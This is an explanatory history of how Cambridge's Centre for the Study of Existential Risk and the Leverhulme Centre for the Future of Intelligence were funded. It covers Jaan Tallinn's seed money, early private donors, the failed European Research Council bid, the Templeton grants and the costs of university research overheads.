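# How Cambridge's existential-risk centres were funded: Templeton, Leverhulme and technology donors

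## The two Cambridge centres and how such centres are paid for

The University of Cambridge has two research centres that study what powerful technologies might do to humanity. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded in 2012, works on threats that could end civilisation or the human species. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), opened in 2016, works on artificial intelligence. Both grew mainly with money from funders other than Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on existential risk.

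An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but it would count as existential only if humanity could never recover from it.

The founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) were Huw Price, then the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also provided seed money. According to its *About us* page, CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, and its full-time team later grew to fourteen. The team works on biological and environmental risks, risks from AI, and how to manage extreme technological risk more generally. This breadth can help with funding, because a foundation with no particular interest in human extinction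 may still want to pay for work on the climate.

CFI grew out of CSER, with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research. Its partner universities have included Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, according to Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Human extinction is a small part of its work. *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a University of Cambridge page for prospective donors, lists subjects ranging from algorithmic transparency and automated warfare to consciousness, feminist AI and the effects of AI on democracy. Price, who became CFI's academic director, described a set of projects, each led by an academic and most employing one or more postdoctoral researchers. Since November 2023 both centres have belonged to a larger Cambridge body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity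 (ITH). Its third member is the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, according to ITH's *About* page.

### Where a centre's money comes from

A history or chemistry department gets part of its income from students' fees. A research centre usually has few students, so it depends on money raised for it. The terms of that money matter nearly as much as the amount.

Much of the funding for such centres comes as restricted grants, which they may spend only on the project and the kinds of cost named in the award. If a foundation funds a two-year study of volcanic eruptions, for example, the centre cannot use any money left over to pay its administrator. Core funding covers the director, administrators and premises, which restricted grants leave out. It tends to be harder to raise, presumably because funders can more easily point to a research report than to a well-run office as a result of their funding.

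CSER had existed for more than a decade but still needed an outside donor to pay for its director. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that passes on money from technology donors, gave support that let the centre fund the post for five years, and Matthew Connelly took it up in July 2023. According to *University of Cambridge*, an entry in FLI's public list of grants, the centre could not have recruited a director without this help.

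A gift usually has fewer conditions than a grant. The donor may name a purpose but seldom asks for particular results by a particular date. Gifts also depend a good deal on personal ties. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes a donor who came to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) through his friendship with Rees. On its *Support us* page, CSER asks for contributions towards workshops, visiting experts, public lectures and postdoctoral researchers.

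An endowment is a gift that the university invests so that the centre can spend the returns but not the capital. Matched funding is money that one donor promises on condition that others give a corresponding amount. An established post is a permanent university position that the university pays for out of its general budget. Its holder keeps the job whether or not the next grant application succeeds, so even one such post is worth much more to a centre than the salary.

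### What one researcher costs, and who pays

British universities distinguish the cost of a research project from its price. The cost, or "full economic cost", is everything the university spends to make the research possible, and the price is what the funder agrees to pay. The University of Cambridge's *Costing and pricing* guidance divides the cost into direct costs, such as the researcher's salary and travel, and overhead, which covers costs that no single project generates by itself, such as buildings, libraries, personnel departments and computing. The university charges overhead at a flat rate for each full-time researcher, regardless of seniority.

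The University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertised a postdoctoral post at CSER with a salary between £37,694 and £46,049. As an example, assume one year's salary is £42,000, the employer's pension and national insurance contributions add £11,000, and the researcher spends £3,000 on travel, though these figures vary. For the overhead, the University of Cambridge's *Understanding Research Financials in the Arts, Humanities and Social Sciences* (2024) gives annual rates for 2023–24 of £12,355 for an office-based researcher's share of the estate and £74,984 for indirect costs.

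| One postdoctoral researcher, one year | £ |
|---|---|
| Salary, employer's contributions and travel (direct cost) | 56,000 |
| Estate | 12,355 |
| Indirect costs | 74,984 |
| **Full economic cost** | **143,339** |
| A charity that covers direct costs only pays | 56,000 |
| Government top-up, at about 18p per £1 of charity money | 10,266 |
| **Left for the university to find** | **77,073** |

The charity in this example has covered 39 per cent of the full cost of a researcher, though it reasonably believes it has paid for one. A government research council normally pays 80 per cent of full cost, so it would have paid about £115,000 for the same person and left the university about £29,000 short.

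The top-up in the table comes from a public fund meant to reduce this problem. UKRI, the government's research funding agency, lists £26.1 million for Cambridge in its *2026 to 2027 grant data tables*, a little over 18 pence for each pound of the university's average annual research income from charities. The example assumes that the grant qualifies. A gift from a private individual might well attract no top-up, and the gap would then be the whole £87,339.

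For a single appointment the gap is surely smaller, because an extra postdoctoral researcher who takes an empty desk does not add £87,000 to the university's bills. The overhead rate is an average over everybody, and it includes items such as a margin for future investment and the time academics spend writing grant proposals. But the university also has to pay for shared services such as the library and the payroll office, and it could not cover them if it counted only the extra cost of each new researcher.

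National figures also show a shortfall. The Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), an official analysis of university costs, found that research for UK charities recovered 55.8 per cent of its full cost in England and Northern Ireland, against 69.8 per cent for the research councils. The Cambridge example is below the charity average, probably because overheads are a flat charge per researcher, which makes them a smaller share of the total for a laboratory grant with a large equipment budget. Philosophers and policy researchers are cheap to employ, so their overheads look large by comparison. The same analysis put the total shortfall on research at almost £5.5 billion. Teaching outside the publicly funded system, mainly of overseas students, made a surplus of about £3.6 billion, so those students' fees in effect help to pay for charities' research.

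The University of Cambridge's 2019 *Briefing note* on overheads requires a department to make up the difference when a grant doesn't cover the direct costs, and the head of department must decide whether the application should go ahead. The note lists the Leverhulme Trust among the charities from which Cambridge expects full direct costs plus whatever overhead the charity's terms allow. Any unpaid overheads fall mostly on the university's general budget, which Cambridge calls the Chest. The university's *Chest income and expenditure* table records a deficit of £56.4 million in 2024–25, which the proposed allocations for 2026–27 would reduce to £8.0 million.

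The published overhead rates have also risen. The two charges for an office-based researcher came to £65,746 a year in 2019 and were a third higher by 2023–24. The University of Cambridge fixes its estimate of a project's indirect costs before the award, so the increase affects only new applications. A charity that pays only direct costs therefore leaves a larger gap on paper when it funds a second researcher than it did with the first. University administrators may hope that a centre funded by such grants will get its next grant from a research council, even if they are proud of the centre.

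### Why the staff and the centre have end dates

The university can safely promise a salary only while it has the money, so a three-year grant produces three-year jobs. In 2019, for example, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) advertised for a public policy researcher on a project that the Templeton World Charity Foundation was paying for. The notice, *Research Associate/Senior Research Associate in Public Policy for Global Risk (Fixed Term)*, gave 30 November 2022 as the end of the funding. The post CSER advertised in June 2026, with money from the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, ends on 30 September 2028. Another 2026 post, which the University of Cambridge advertised as part of a government-funded programme to connect researchers with civil servants, has funds until 31 July 2029.

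Such job notices often add that the money is available until the given date "in the first instance", which leaves room for an extension if more is found. In practice, a researcher with a year left on a contract starts to look for other work, and if a new grant arrives three months late, the centre can lose someone it spent two years training. Meanwhile, senior staff spend time on grant applications that they could spend on research.

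The same applies to the centre as a whole. When its last grant ends, it can no longer pay anybody unless it has raised new money or holds permanent posts. The 2026 advertisements show that CSER has money for at least one researcher until the middle of 2029, but not whether it will have money for a director. A centre with several grants that end in different years shrinks and grows, while a centre with one very large grant can look secure for most of a decade and then have to replace all of its funding at once.

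An endowment would remove the end date but require a much larger gift. If the university paid out 4 per cent of the capital each year (an assumed rate), a donor would have to give £1.4 million to cover the £56,000 annual direct cost of the researcher in the example, and the university would still have to cover the overhead. The same £1.4 million spent outright would employ five such people for five years. Donors who think the dangers are near therefore have a reason to prefer spending the money outright.

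### Open Philanthropy and money from elsewhere

Open Philanthropy, which advises donors and recommends grants, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, and its grants for technical research on AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million. Leverhulme's £10 million for CFI, spread over ten years, comes to £1 million a year, less than a hundredth of what Coefficient Giving now spends on technical AI safety research.

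This comparison needs some care because much of Coefficient Giving's money goes to causes other than existential risk, such as farm animal welfare, housing reform and global health. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), for example, announced funding for programmes to save and improve lives. Coefficient Giving was also once a smaller funder of work on existential risk. It began to fund AI safety in 2015, when by its own account very few philanthropists took the subject seriously, and as late as 2019 it started what became one of its best-known training programmes with a grant of $250,000. The £10 million for a single centre in 2015 was large by comparison.

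When one organisation pays for a large part of a field, its staff's views about which questions matter can become the field's views, and a change in its priorities can affect many research groups in the same year. People who worry about this often recommend a wider spread of funders. The Cambridge centres had several funders more or less from the start, so one can look at how that affected them. It may have given them independence, but it may also have meant more applications to write, more sets of conditions to satisfy, and no single funder who felt responsible for keeping the centres running.

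### What the public record contains

Evidence about the centres' funding is scattered across several kinds of source. Some funders publish databases that list each grant's recipient and amount, with a sentence or two on its purpose. FLI's entry for CSER is typical. It lists $1,000,000 as the "amount recommended", which is what the funder decided to give and does not show how much the centre spent in any one year. Funders and universities also announce large awards, usually with the headline sum and the length of the grant. The centres' own progress reports describe what they did with the money and sometimes name who gave it. Job advertisements often name a funder and a closing date, but seldom give the size of the grant behind the post.

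No full public accounts of either centre have been found. Both are part of the University of Cambridge, which reports its finances as a whole in documents such as its *Annual Reports Financial Statements 2025*. CSER thanks its benefactors on its website but does not state what each gave.

Adding up the known awards therefore gives a rough minimum for each centre's income, which may leave out private gifts entirely. The total could also be too high, because a donor who gives through an intermediary can appear twice, once under their own name and once under the fund's, and because a grant announced in dollars one year may reach Cambridge in pounds over the next five. The funders' lists also omit the costs that the university itself absorbs, which in the example above were more than the charity's whole contribution.

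## Jaan Tallinn's seed money and the first private donors, 2012 to 2015

In 2011 Huw Price shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, who told him he spent a lot of his time trying to persuade people to take the risks of AI more seriously. According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), Price and Martin Rees later arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge. When the three met there, they agreed to set up CSER.

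The three founders launched a website in June 2012. In The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, they say they still aim to establish a research centre within the university. When the University of Cambridge announced CSER in November 2012, it wrote only that the three had come together to "propose" a centre. The news attracted a good deal of interest, and people began to ask what the centre was doing. For some time it was mostly fundraising, because it had no premises or long-term funding.

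The founders announced the centre before anyone had paid for it, when reputation was the main thing they had to offer. Price said in the announcement that he wanted Cambridge to give the subject "prominence and academic respectability". The founders also recruited an advisory board that included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the philosopher David Chalmers. Price told Hebden that they had chosen such people to counter "any perception of flakiness". The centre still needed money for salaries, and the university did not provide it on the strength of the board's reputation.

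### How much Tallinn gave, and what it paid for

Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a profile from the winter of 2018, puts Tallinn's "initial outlay" at close to $200,000. This appears to be the only publicly available figure for his seed gift. The profile gives no source for it and does not make clear whether he paid it all at once. Later references to the sum seem to go back to the same profile, so they do not confirm it. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* mentions only a "generous donation".

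If the figure is about right, the gift was worth some £125,000 at 2012 exchange rates. That would have paid for the postdoctoral researcher in the earlier example, who cost £56,000 a year before overheads, for a little over two years, or somewhat longer at 2012 salaries. The gift was smaller than some of Tallinn's others. By 2018 he had given more than $600,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on AI safety, and more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005.

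CSER spent the seed money on a lecture series, workshops, public outreach, and staff time for grant applications and fundraising. These were mostly core costs and did not include a researcher.

Although Tallinn's concern was AI, he seems not to have asked CSER to work only on that. Under Rees's influence, the centre soon also covered synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering. Tallinn told Popular Science that the more familiar dangers were "gateway drugs", since people who came to CSER worried about the climate might stay to worry about superintelligent machines. He therefore had his own reason to fund a broad centre.

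### A manager from Oxford and a host in Cambridge

Part of the gift paid for some of the time of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's academic manager. Price had contacted FHI soon after the announcement to suggest joint funding applications, and FHI staff helped CSER behind the scenes for about nine months. Ó hÉigeartaigh then became CSER's acting manager, initially for six to twelve months. Under this arrangement, which academics call a buyout, CSER paid FHI for a fraction of his time, and FHI could use the money to hire part-time staff to take over some of his duties and help with some of CSER's work. CSER got an experienced fundraiser without having to offer anyone a full-time job.

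The founders could not easily have done this work themselves, since all three had other commitments. One reader of Ó hÉigeartaigh's forum post, *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, complained that the organisers ought to give their own money or time, and that groups of this kind spent more effort fighting for funds than working on the risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that they were already giving both. Price and Rees were not rich enough to fund a research centre, and he thought filling in forms was a poor use of their time when they could be meeting funders and policymakers. He added that a centre with money from respected academic funders "probably looks more reputable" than one that relies on its founders' donations.

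The reader had a point about the effort spent on fundraising. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's last argument explains much of what CSER did next. Even if Tallinn had been willing to pay for everything, the founders would have had a reason to seek other funding, because a research council grant also shows that other academics take the subject seriously.

FHI gave CSER's establishment the highest priority rather than treating a second centre as a rival for scarce money. Its staff valued the research CSER would do, and they expected a centre at Cambridge to improve the standing of the whole field. They also thought that policymakers and the public would listen to people like Rees and Price. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted both centres to seek large funds that other existential-risk groups could not apply for, so that they would not divert donations from those groups.

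Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) calls Ó hÉigeartaigh "instrumental" in making CSER real and describes CSER and FHI as "sibling institutes". Sandberg worked at FHI and had good reason to remember its contribution warmly, but the dates support the account. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (2014) lists him as both FHI's senior academic manager and CSER's project manager. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates his appointment as CSER's executive director to October 2014 and the end of his FHI post to April 2015. CSER therefore depended on someone who also worked at Oxford for most of its first two and a half years.

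Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host CSER and provide logistical support, which allowed the founders to officially establish it. The university's Centre for Science and Policy offered to help with introductions to policymakers.

CSER had a host but no building of its own, and as late as April 2015 Hebden wrote that it "isn't really there" as a physical place. At least one potential applicant for a research post could not tell how much of the work was science, partly because CSER came under a humanities centre.

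### The failed European bid

CSER's first application was for a very large grant, which would have funded a five-year programme. In January 2013 it applied with FHI to the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of academic research, for a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The four investigators were Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who works on sustainability and on what people owe to later generations.

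The proposal got through the first two rounds, and CSER hoped to hire a full research team in the spring of 2014, but the ERC rejected it in the last round. CSER told its supporters that the assessors had ranked the proposal highly. Ó hÉigeartaigh was franker and called it "always a long shot", because the team had asked for a lot of money for work outside the traditional academic disciplines. An application to the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, failed in the same way that autumn. In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh helped a candidate apply, unsuccessfully, for a postdoctoral project on the extreme risks of cooling the planet with sulphate particles, which would have included a stay with a climate group in Germany.

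Unsuccessful applicants have a motive to blame the novelty of their subject, but in this case there is some outside evidence. In August 2015 the ERC gave Bostrom €2 million for a project at FHI on how to make decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). The ERC was therefore willing to fund research on catastrophe. Bostrom's project built on decision theory, an established field, and did not require a new centre or a new science. By then he had also published *Superintelligence*, a bestselling book on the dangers of advanced AI. One award is weak evidence, but it fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the size of the first request and its lack of an academic home were the problem.

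The failed bid still helped CSER. It had brought in Dasgupta, whom a submission to the REF, the national assessment of research at British universities, later listed as CSER's chair. When CSER recruited its first researchers in 2015, one of the projects it offered was to work with him on whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle extreme risks from technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought that several foundations might like the type of programme the ERC had turned down, and he planned to send them proposals early in 2014.

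### Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz

The ERC's decision left CSER with a manager and a distinguished board but still no research programme, and Tallinn's seed money was presumably running down. Two private donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, agreed to add to it. CSER announced their gifts in an undated notice, probably from early 2014, without saying how much either gave. The money was to cover workshops and lectures, grant-writing and fundraising, a research network, and media work over the coming year. Tallinn had paid for much the same things, so the new gifts mainly gave CSER another year to find a large grant.

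Elenowitz was managing director of Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies, and chaired the advisory council of the Yale Entrepreneurial Institute. She had already worked with Cambridge's Development Office, so CSER may well have met her through ordinary university fundraising. If so, being part of Cambridge had started to bring CSER donors as well as prestige.

Wage was part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He belonged to 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice with that aim, and had helped to set up The Life You Can Save, which encourages people to give to effective charities. He worked in finance and donated to the causes that his own research suggested were most important.

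His gift makes it harder to treat money from outside Open Philanthropy as money from outside effective altruism. Open Philanthropy also looks for the causes where a donation does the most good, and a private donor who has followed the same arguments may well support the same work. Tallinn has also given to the movement. The circle was small, and Nick Beckstead, who interviewed Ó hÉigeartaigh in the 2014 conversation, was a research fellow at FHI and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Donors like Wage reduce the risk from a single organisation withdrawing its support, but they do less to address the worry that everybody who pays for the research has the same view of what matters.

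CSER's founders asked the people and institutions that might conceivably say yes. They did not choose these donors to avoid Open Philanthropy, which only began to fund AI safety in 2015.

### From seed money to a research team

CSER's early gifts paid for someone to write applications for restricted grants, work that has to be done before any grant money arrives. In an established department, a professor can do this on a university salary, but CSER's professors had little time to spare. A fairly small amount of flexible money thus let the centre apply for much larger restricted grants.

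The gifts also helped CSER to become known. The German government's scientific attaché approached CSER in October 2013, and CSER helped to organise a meeting with Germany on existential risk in September 2014. Two workshops followed, one of them on flu transmission and hosted by Volkswagen. In early 2015 CSER began a monthly seminar with a debate on whether scientists should make bird flu more transmissible in the laboratory. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that the risk of an accidental pandemic was unacceptable, and Derek Smith, who had co-written one of the original studies, defended the research. Such events cost little compared with a research post, and they gave CSER a record of activity to show foundations.

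Hebden reported that by April 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised enough from grants and individual donors to fund three postdoctoral researchers. Some of this money was not tied to a project, so CSER could invite candidates to propose their own in up to 1,500 words. It hired Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who came from Google; Yang Liu, who worked on logic and decision theory at Columbia University; and Bonnie Wintle, a specialist in spotting emerging risks. When CSER recruited again that autumn, it advertised four specific jobs on a project with a single funder, which gave candidates much less room to design their own work.

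Besides $200,000 and two gifts of unknown size, CSER had its founders' reputations, FHI's help and a host in Cambridge, so the money does not deserve all the credit. Its effect is also hard to judge because few people write histories of centres that spent a similar sum and never won a grant. Progress was slow, with almost three years between the announcement and the arrival of the first postdoctoral researcher. But without the early gifts, it is hard to see who would have written one application after another until a funder agreed. The first large grant came from a foundation, as Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* has a listed start date of 1 October 2015. By that autumn, Ó hÉigeartaigh was working for CSER full-time, and the centre had funding for half of Price's time.

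## The two Templeton grants to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) mostly funds research on religion, character and human nature. The investor John Templeton founded it in 1996, according to the foundation's *Transforming lives across the world*, and its mission is to support work on what it means to be human. It nevertheless awarded CSER two grants, totalling $4.35 million, to study how humanity might end and how to prevent it.

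### Which Templeton foundation, and why

"Templeton money" can come from any of three charities: the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF), the John Templeton Foundation and the Templeton Religion Trust, according to TWCF's *Sir John Templeton*. The John Templeton Foundation is an American private foundation with an office in West Conshohocken, Pennsylvania, according to its 2023 tax return, *Form 990-PF*. TWCF works from Nassau in the Bahamas, where Sir John Templeton moved in the late 1960s. Its new president will also lead the Religion Trust, according to TWCF's *Francis Campbell appointed TWCF President*.

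The charities' interests overlap a good deal. Carleton University's *John Templeton Foundation Core Funding Areas* lists five themes for the American foundation: science and the "big questions", character, individual freedom and free markets, exceptional talent and genius, and genetics. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Core Funding Areas* lists much the same five, plus voluntary family planning. TWCF devotes more than 60 per cent of its resources to the big questions, which for it include the nature of God, cosmology and consciousness.

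TWCF filed both of its CSER grants under "Other Charitable Purposes", which is not one of these themes. It does not seem to have explained the choice in public, but the work would have fitted awkwardly anywhere else. For example, the genetics theme covers modified organisms that might produce more food or energy, but does not mention engineered diseases. Applicants who want to study the natural world under the big questions must explain their project's theological or philosophical impact. CSER presumably did not have to do this, which was convenient for a centre that wanted scientists to take it seriously. But a foundation may find it easier to drop a subject outside its main themes.

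Templeton World Charity Foundation gives only a very general reason for supporting CSER, "to better understand the threats facing our world". Rees won the Templeton Prize in 2011, which John Templeton had created in 1972 to honour innovators in what he saw as life's spiritual dimension. The award may have made Rees familiar to people at the foundation, but there is no public evidence that it led to the grants, and Price directed the first one.

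### The size of the grants

TWCF's public database has an entry for each grant. The later one appears in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*.

| | Managing Extreme Technological Risk | A Science of Global Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grant number | 0128 | 0367 |
| Amount | $2,744,668 | $1,606,435 |
| Start | 1 October 2015 | 1 December 2019 |
| End | 30 September 2018 | 30 November 2022 |
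| Average per year | about $915,000 | about $535,000 |
| Director | Huw Price | Martin Rees |

The yearly rate fell by 41 per cent in dollars but by a little under a third in pounds, because sterling lost value after the Brexit referendum. In pounds, the grants were worth roughly £600,000 and £410,000 a year. These estimates use the exchange rates of the months in which the grants began, and the real figures depend on when the university converted the money.

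The 2015 grant was nearly fourteen times the size of Tallinn's reported seed gift. At the £56,000 direct cost in the earlier example, £600,000 would pay for ten postdoctoral researchers for a year. But the grant also had to cover conferences and other expenses, and its budget is not public.

### The research programme of 2015

Much of the research plan predated the grant. In April 2015 CSER was already recruiting for a two-year project called "Towards a science of extreme technological risk". CSER's *Postdoctoral researcher* describes a project directed by Price that included work with Dasgupta on ethics, and the Templeton programme included much the same work that autumn.

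The plan may go back further still, as a version of the bid that the European Research Council (ERC) had rejected. All four investigators from that bid took part in the Templeton project. Price directed it, Rees worked on the responsible development of risky technologies, and Dasgupta and Bostrom were among its advisers, according to an interview Ó hÉigeartaigh gave to Templeton World Charity Foundation.

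The team used "extreme technological risks" to mean possible catastrophes that new technologies might cause, either by giving a few people the power to do terrible harm or, in the case of AI, because people lose control of it. It wanted general methods for spotting, assessing and reducing such risks, so that nobody would have to start afresh with each new technology. It proposed to begin with a rough model of what managing these risks requires, test parts of the model, and correct it. The summary that Templeton World Charity Foundation published also includes the hope of substantially reducing the long-term risk of extinction. Nobody could check after three years whether that risk had fallen, so one has to judge the grant by the research and the team.

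Dasgupta's part of the programme concerned how to value the prevention of extreme risks, and SJ Beard joined CSER to work on it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This works fairly well for road safety, but extinction would be an enormous loss with a small probability that nobody can measure, so a slightly different guess can reverse the recommendation. The answer also depends on how much weight one gives to people who may never be born. CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) lists both problems among the topics, along with how extreme risks compare with other global priorities.

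William Sutherland, a Cambridge conservation scientist, worked with Bonnie Wintle on horizon-scanning, in which experts propose and then rank little-noticed developments that may matter later. A 2016 workshop on biological engineering led to a paper on 20 emerging issues. The programme also produced an online register of research on existential risk. CSER (2020) reported that 51 people had screened 10,001 abstracts for the register in its first ten months, using machine learning to reduce the reading.

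Price and Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science, studied whether the culture of science is suited to extreme risks. Scientists usually try harder to avoid announcing a false result than to avoid missing a true one, but missing a true warning of catastrophe may be worse than issuing a false one. Robert Doubleday, of the Centre for Science and Policy, was the senior partner in a fourth sub-project, on how to make developers of new technologies more aware of risks without discouraging useful inventions.

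### From one researcher to eight

CSER had one researcher in September 2015 and eight by August 2016, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), which covers the year since the centre secured its grants. Besides Beard, Currie and Wintle, the team included Shahar Avin, who was classifying global catastrophes; Yang Liu, who worked on decision theory for advanced AI; Catherine Rhodes, on biological risks; and Julius Weitzdörfer, on disaster law. Tatsuya Amano was due to start in September on environmental catastrophes. The centre had hoped to have nine or ten postdoctoral researchers by then.

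TWCF was responsible for only part of this growth, since CSER had already chosen Avin, Liu and Wintle when it advertised the Templeton programme's four posts, three for researchers and one for a manager. But without the programme, the centre would have had a handful of people working on separate projects, and they would have been much less of a team.

According to its project page, CSER based the programme on the hypothesis that people who study these risks together in one centre will find things they would miss separately. This is hard to test without a second centre where people study the risks separately. One piece of evidence in its favour is a paper by Avin, Wintle and colleagues that classifies catastrophes by the critical systems they damage, how they spread, and why attempts to prevent or limit them fail. For example, a large volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could both block sunlight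 and ruin harvests, so the same food reserves might help with either. A specialist in volcanoes or nuclear weapons has less reason to look for such overlaps.

Another paper from the programme reviewed methods for estimating the probability of existential catastrophes. It concluded that researchers in the field often used poor versions of these methods when better ones existed. The review was useful, and its conclusion was somewhat embarrassing because researchers in the field often quote such estimates.

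The grant also paid for CSER's first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016, with a supplementary grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh write in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* that the conference aimed to broaden the field and connect it with other areas of expertise. Many of the talks became papers in a 2018 special issue of the journal *Futures*. Several of the issue's fifteen papers argued that researchers had concentrated too much on sudden disasters such as asteroid strikes, and that a civilisation could also decline slowly through smaller failures that make one another worse. Another recommended a parliamentary group to represent future generations, which its authors had helped to launch in January 2018.

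According to CSER's *CCCR 2018*, a second conference took place at Jesus College on 17 and 18 April 2018, again with Templeton money. The Templeton grant then had less than six months left. The Hauser-Raspe Foundation paid for some of the workshops.

### What the grants did not cover

In the 2016 update, Ó hÉigeartaigh was more worried about administration than about research. He wrote that CSER was "heavily constrained" in project management, communications, fundraising and administration compared with similar organisations, because most of its grants did not allow it to hire people for this work. He did not say which grants he meant, but the Templeton grant was probably one of them, at least in part, since it was by far the largest that CSER is known to have had.

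The Templeton programme did include one manager. CSER advertised the job as a postdoctoral post that combined academic and administrative duties, and normally expected a PhD. The manager would coordinate the sub-projects, present the research to funders and help to win new grants. This was one way to pay for a manager from a research grant, and Ó hÉigeartaigh described the lack of one as CSER's biggest bottleneck. But in the summer of 2016 Rhodes was managing projects as well as doing her own research, and CSER was still looking for an administrator and another project manager. Ó hÉigeartaigh apologised to the centre's supporters for communicating so little over the year, which he put down to the work of setting everything up.

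He especially wanted money without conditions, which CSER could use to organise a workshop at short notice, support a promising PhD student, or strengthen a larger grant application by contributing some of its own funds.

The early grants also had what Ó hÉigeartaigh called a heavy philosophy and social science component. He attributed this partly to CSER's leadership and initial reputation. Price was a well-known philosopher, and a new centre can most easily win funding in fields where its leaders are already known. Some of the papers TWCF lists among the programme's outputs have little to do with viruses or reactors. Two are about whether someone who is still deciding what to do can also assign a probability to doing it, and one is a defence of using narratives to explain the distant past. The question about decisions is connected to CSER's work on how advanced AI might reason, but a donor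 who wanted to prevent pandemics might have preferred to fund more biologists. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to seek more grants for scientists and technologists as the centre gained expertise.

He was also concerned that, without new grants, CSER's overall funding would end in September 2018, the same month as the Templeton grant. The centre had only just finished hiring its first team. It had enough money for most of its planned activities until the middle of 2018, but it had already committed all of its current grant money. He therefore planned to spend the next two years looking for funds that CSER could use after 2018, and not to expand much further.

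### The fourteen months between the grants

TWCF's entries show a gap between the two grants, from the end of September 2018 to the start of December 2019. CSER kept operating during this period and did not shrink noticeably. Its job notices and progress reports suggest that it relied partly on other funders and partly on Templeton money that lasted past the first grant's official end date.

In March 2018, CSER's *We're hiring!* advertised a nine-month horizon-scanning post funded by TWCF, with applications due in April. Even a researcher who started the day after the deadline would have worked until January 2019, more than three months past the grant's listed end. By September, CSER's *Horizon-scanning and Foresight Research Associate* advertised a post in the same sub-project with funding until 31 August 2020. Luke Kemp, who had a background in international relations and climate policy,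 took up the horizon-scanning work that autumn. CSER could now offer nearly two years instead of nine months, so it had probably secured new money over the summer or become more confident about its existing funding.

The Isaac Newton Trust, which funds research at Cambridge, agreed to give £668,145 over five years towards CSER's salaries, according to its *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018). This grant became part of a matched package for 2019 to 2024. It came to about £134,000 a year, less than a quarter of the annual value of the Templeton grant, so CSER needed other funders too. Money from Schmidt Sciences supported a project on extreme risks from chronic disease, which employed two researchers. A centre at Cambridge's business school partly funded Ellen Quigley, who studied how large investors could reduce climate risks, according to CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019). The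 Grantham Foundation agreed to pay for a three-year post on population and the environment.

Templeton money also supported CSER between the two grants. In August 2019 CSER was recruiting for a 12-month post on responsible innovation, one of the original sub-projects, and it reported the following month that TWCF was paying for most of the post. The 2015 grant had officially ended nearly a year earlier, and its successor had not begun.

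The most likely explanation is a no-cost extension, in which a funder lets the recipient keep spending a grant after its official end date. CSER probably had some money left. It had hoped to fill the four Templeton posts by January 2016, but the project on the culture of science had only just started that summer. At £56,000 a year in direct costs, each post that began six months late would have saved £28,000. But there seems to be no public confirmation of an extension, and CSER may instead have been counting on the new grant, which began about three months after applications closed.

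The original sub-projects continued. CSER held workshops on evaluating extreme risks in June 2019, on the governance of biosecurity in July, and on biological engineering in October. Two of the first team left. Currie moved to a lectureship at Exeter in September 2018, the month the grant ended, and Amano was preparing to leave for a fellowship in Queensland in January. Both might have gone anyway, since postdoctoral researchers usually accept good offers, but CSER could not have matched a lectureship with a grant that was about to run out.

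The shortage of administrators seems to have eased too. In late 2018 CSER announced that it had appointed a research administrator and an academic programme manager, but it did not say who was paying them.

### A Science of Global Risk

When TWCF funded CSER again in December 2019, it described the earlier work as a "pilot project", even though that work had cost over a million dollars more than the new project. The new project covered a wider range of dangers. TWCF defined global risks as those whose effects no single region or industry can contain, and gave pandemics, the loss of biodiversity and the malicious use of AI as examples. Such risks need not come from technology or threaten human extinction. The argument for studying them together was that experts on a single danger may miss how it could set off or worsen another.

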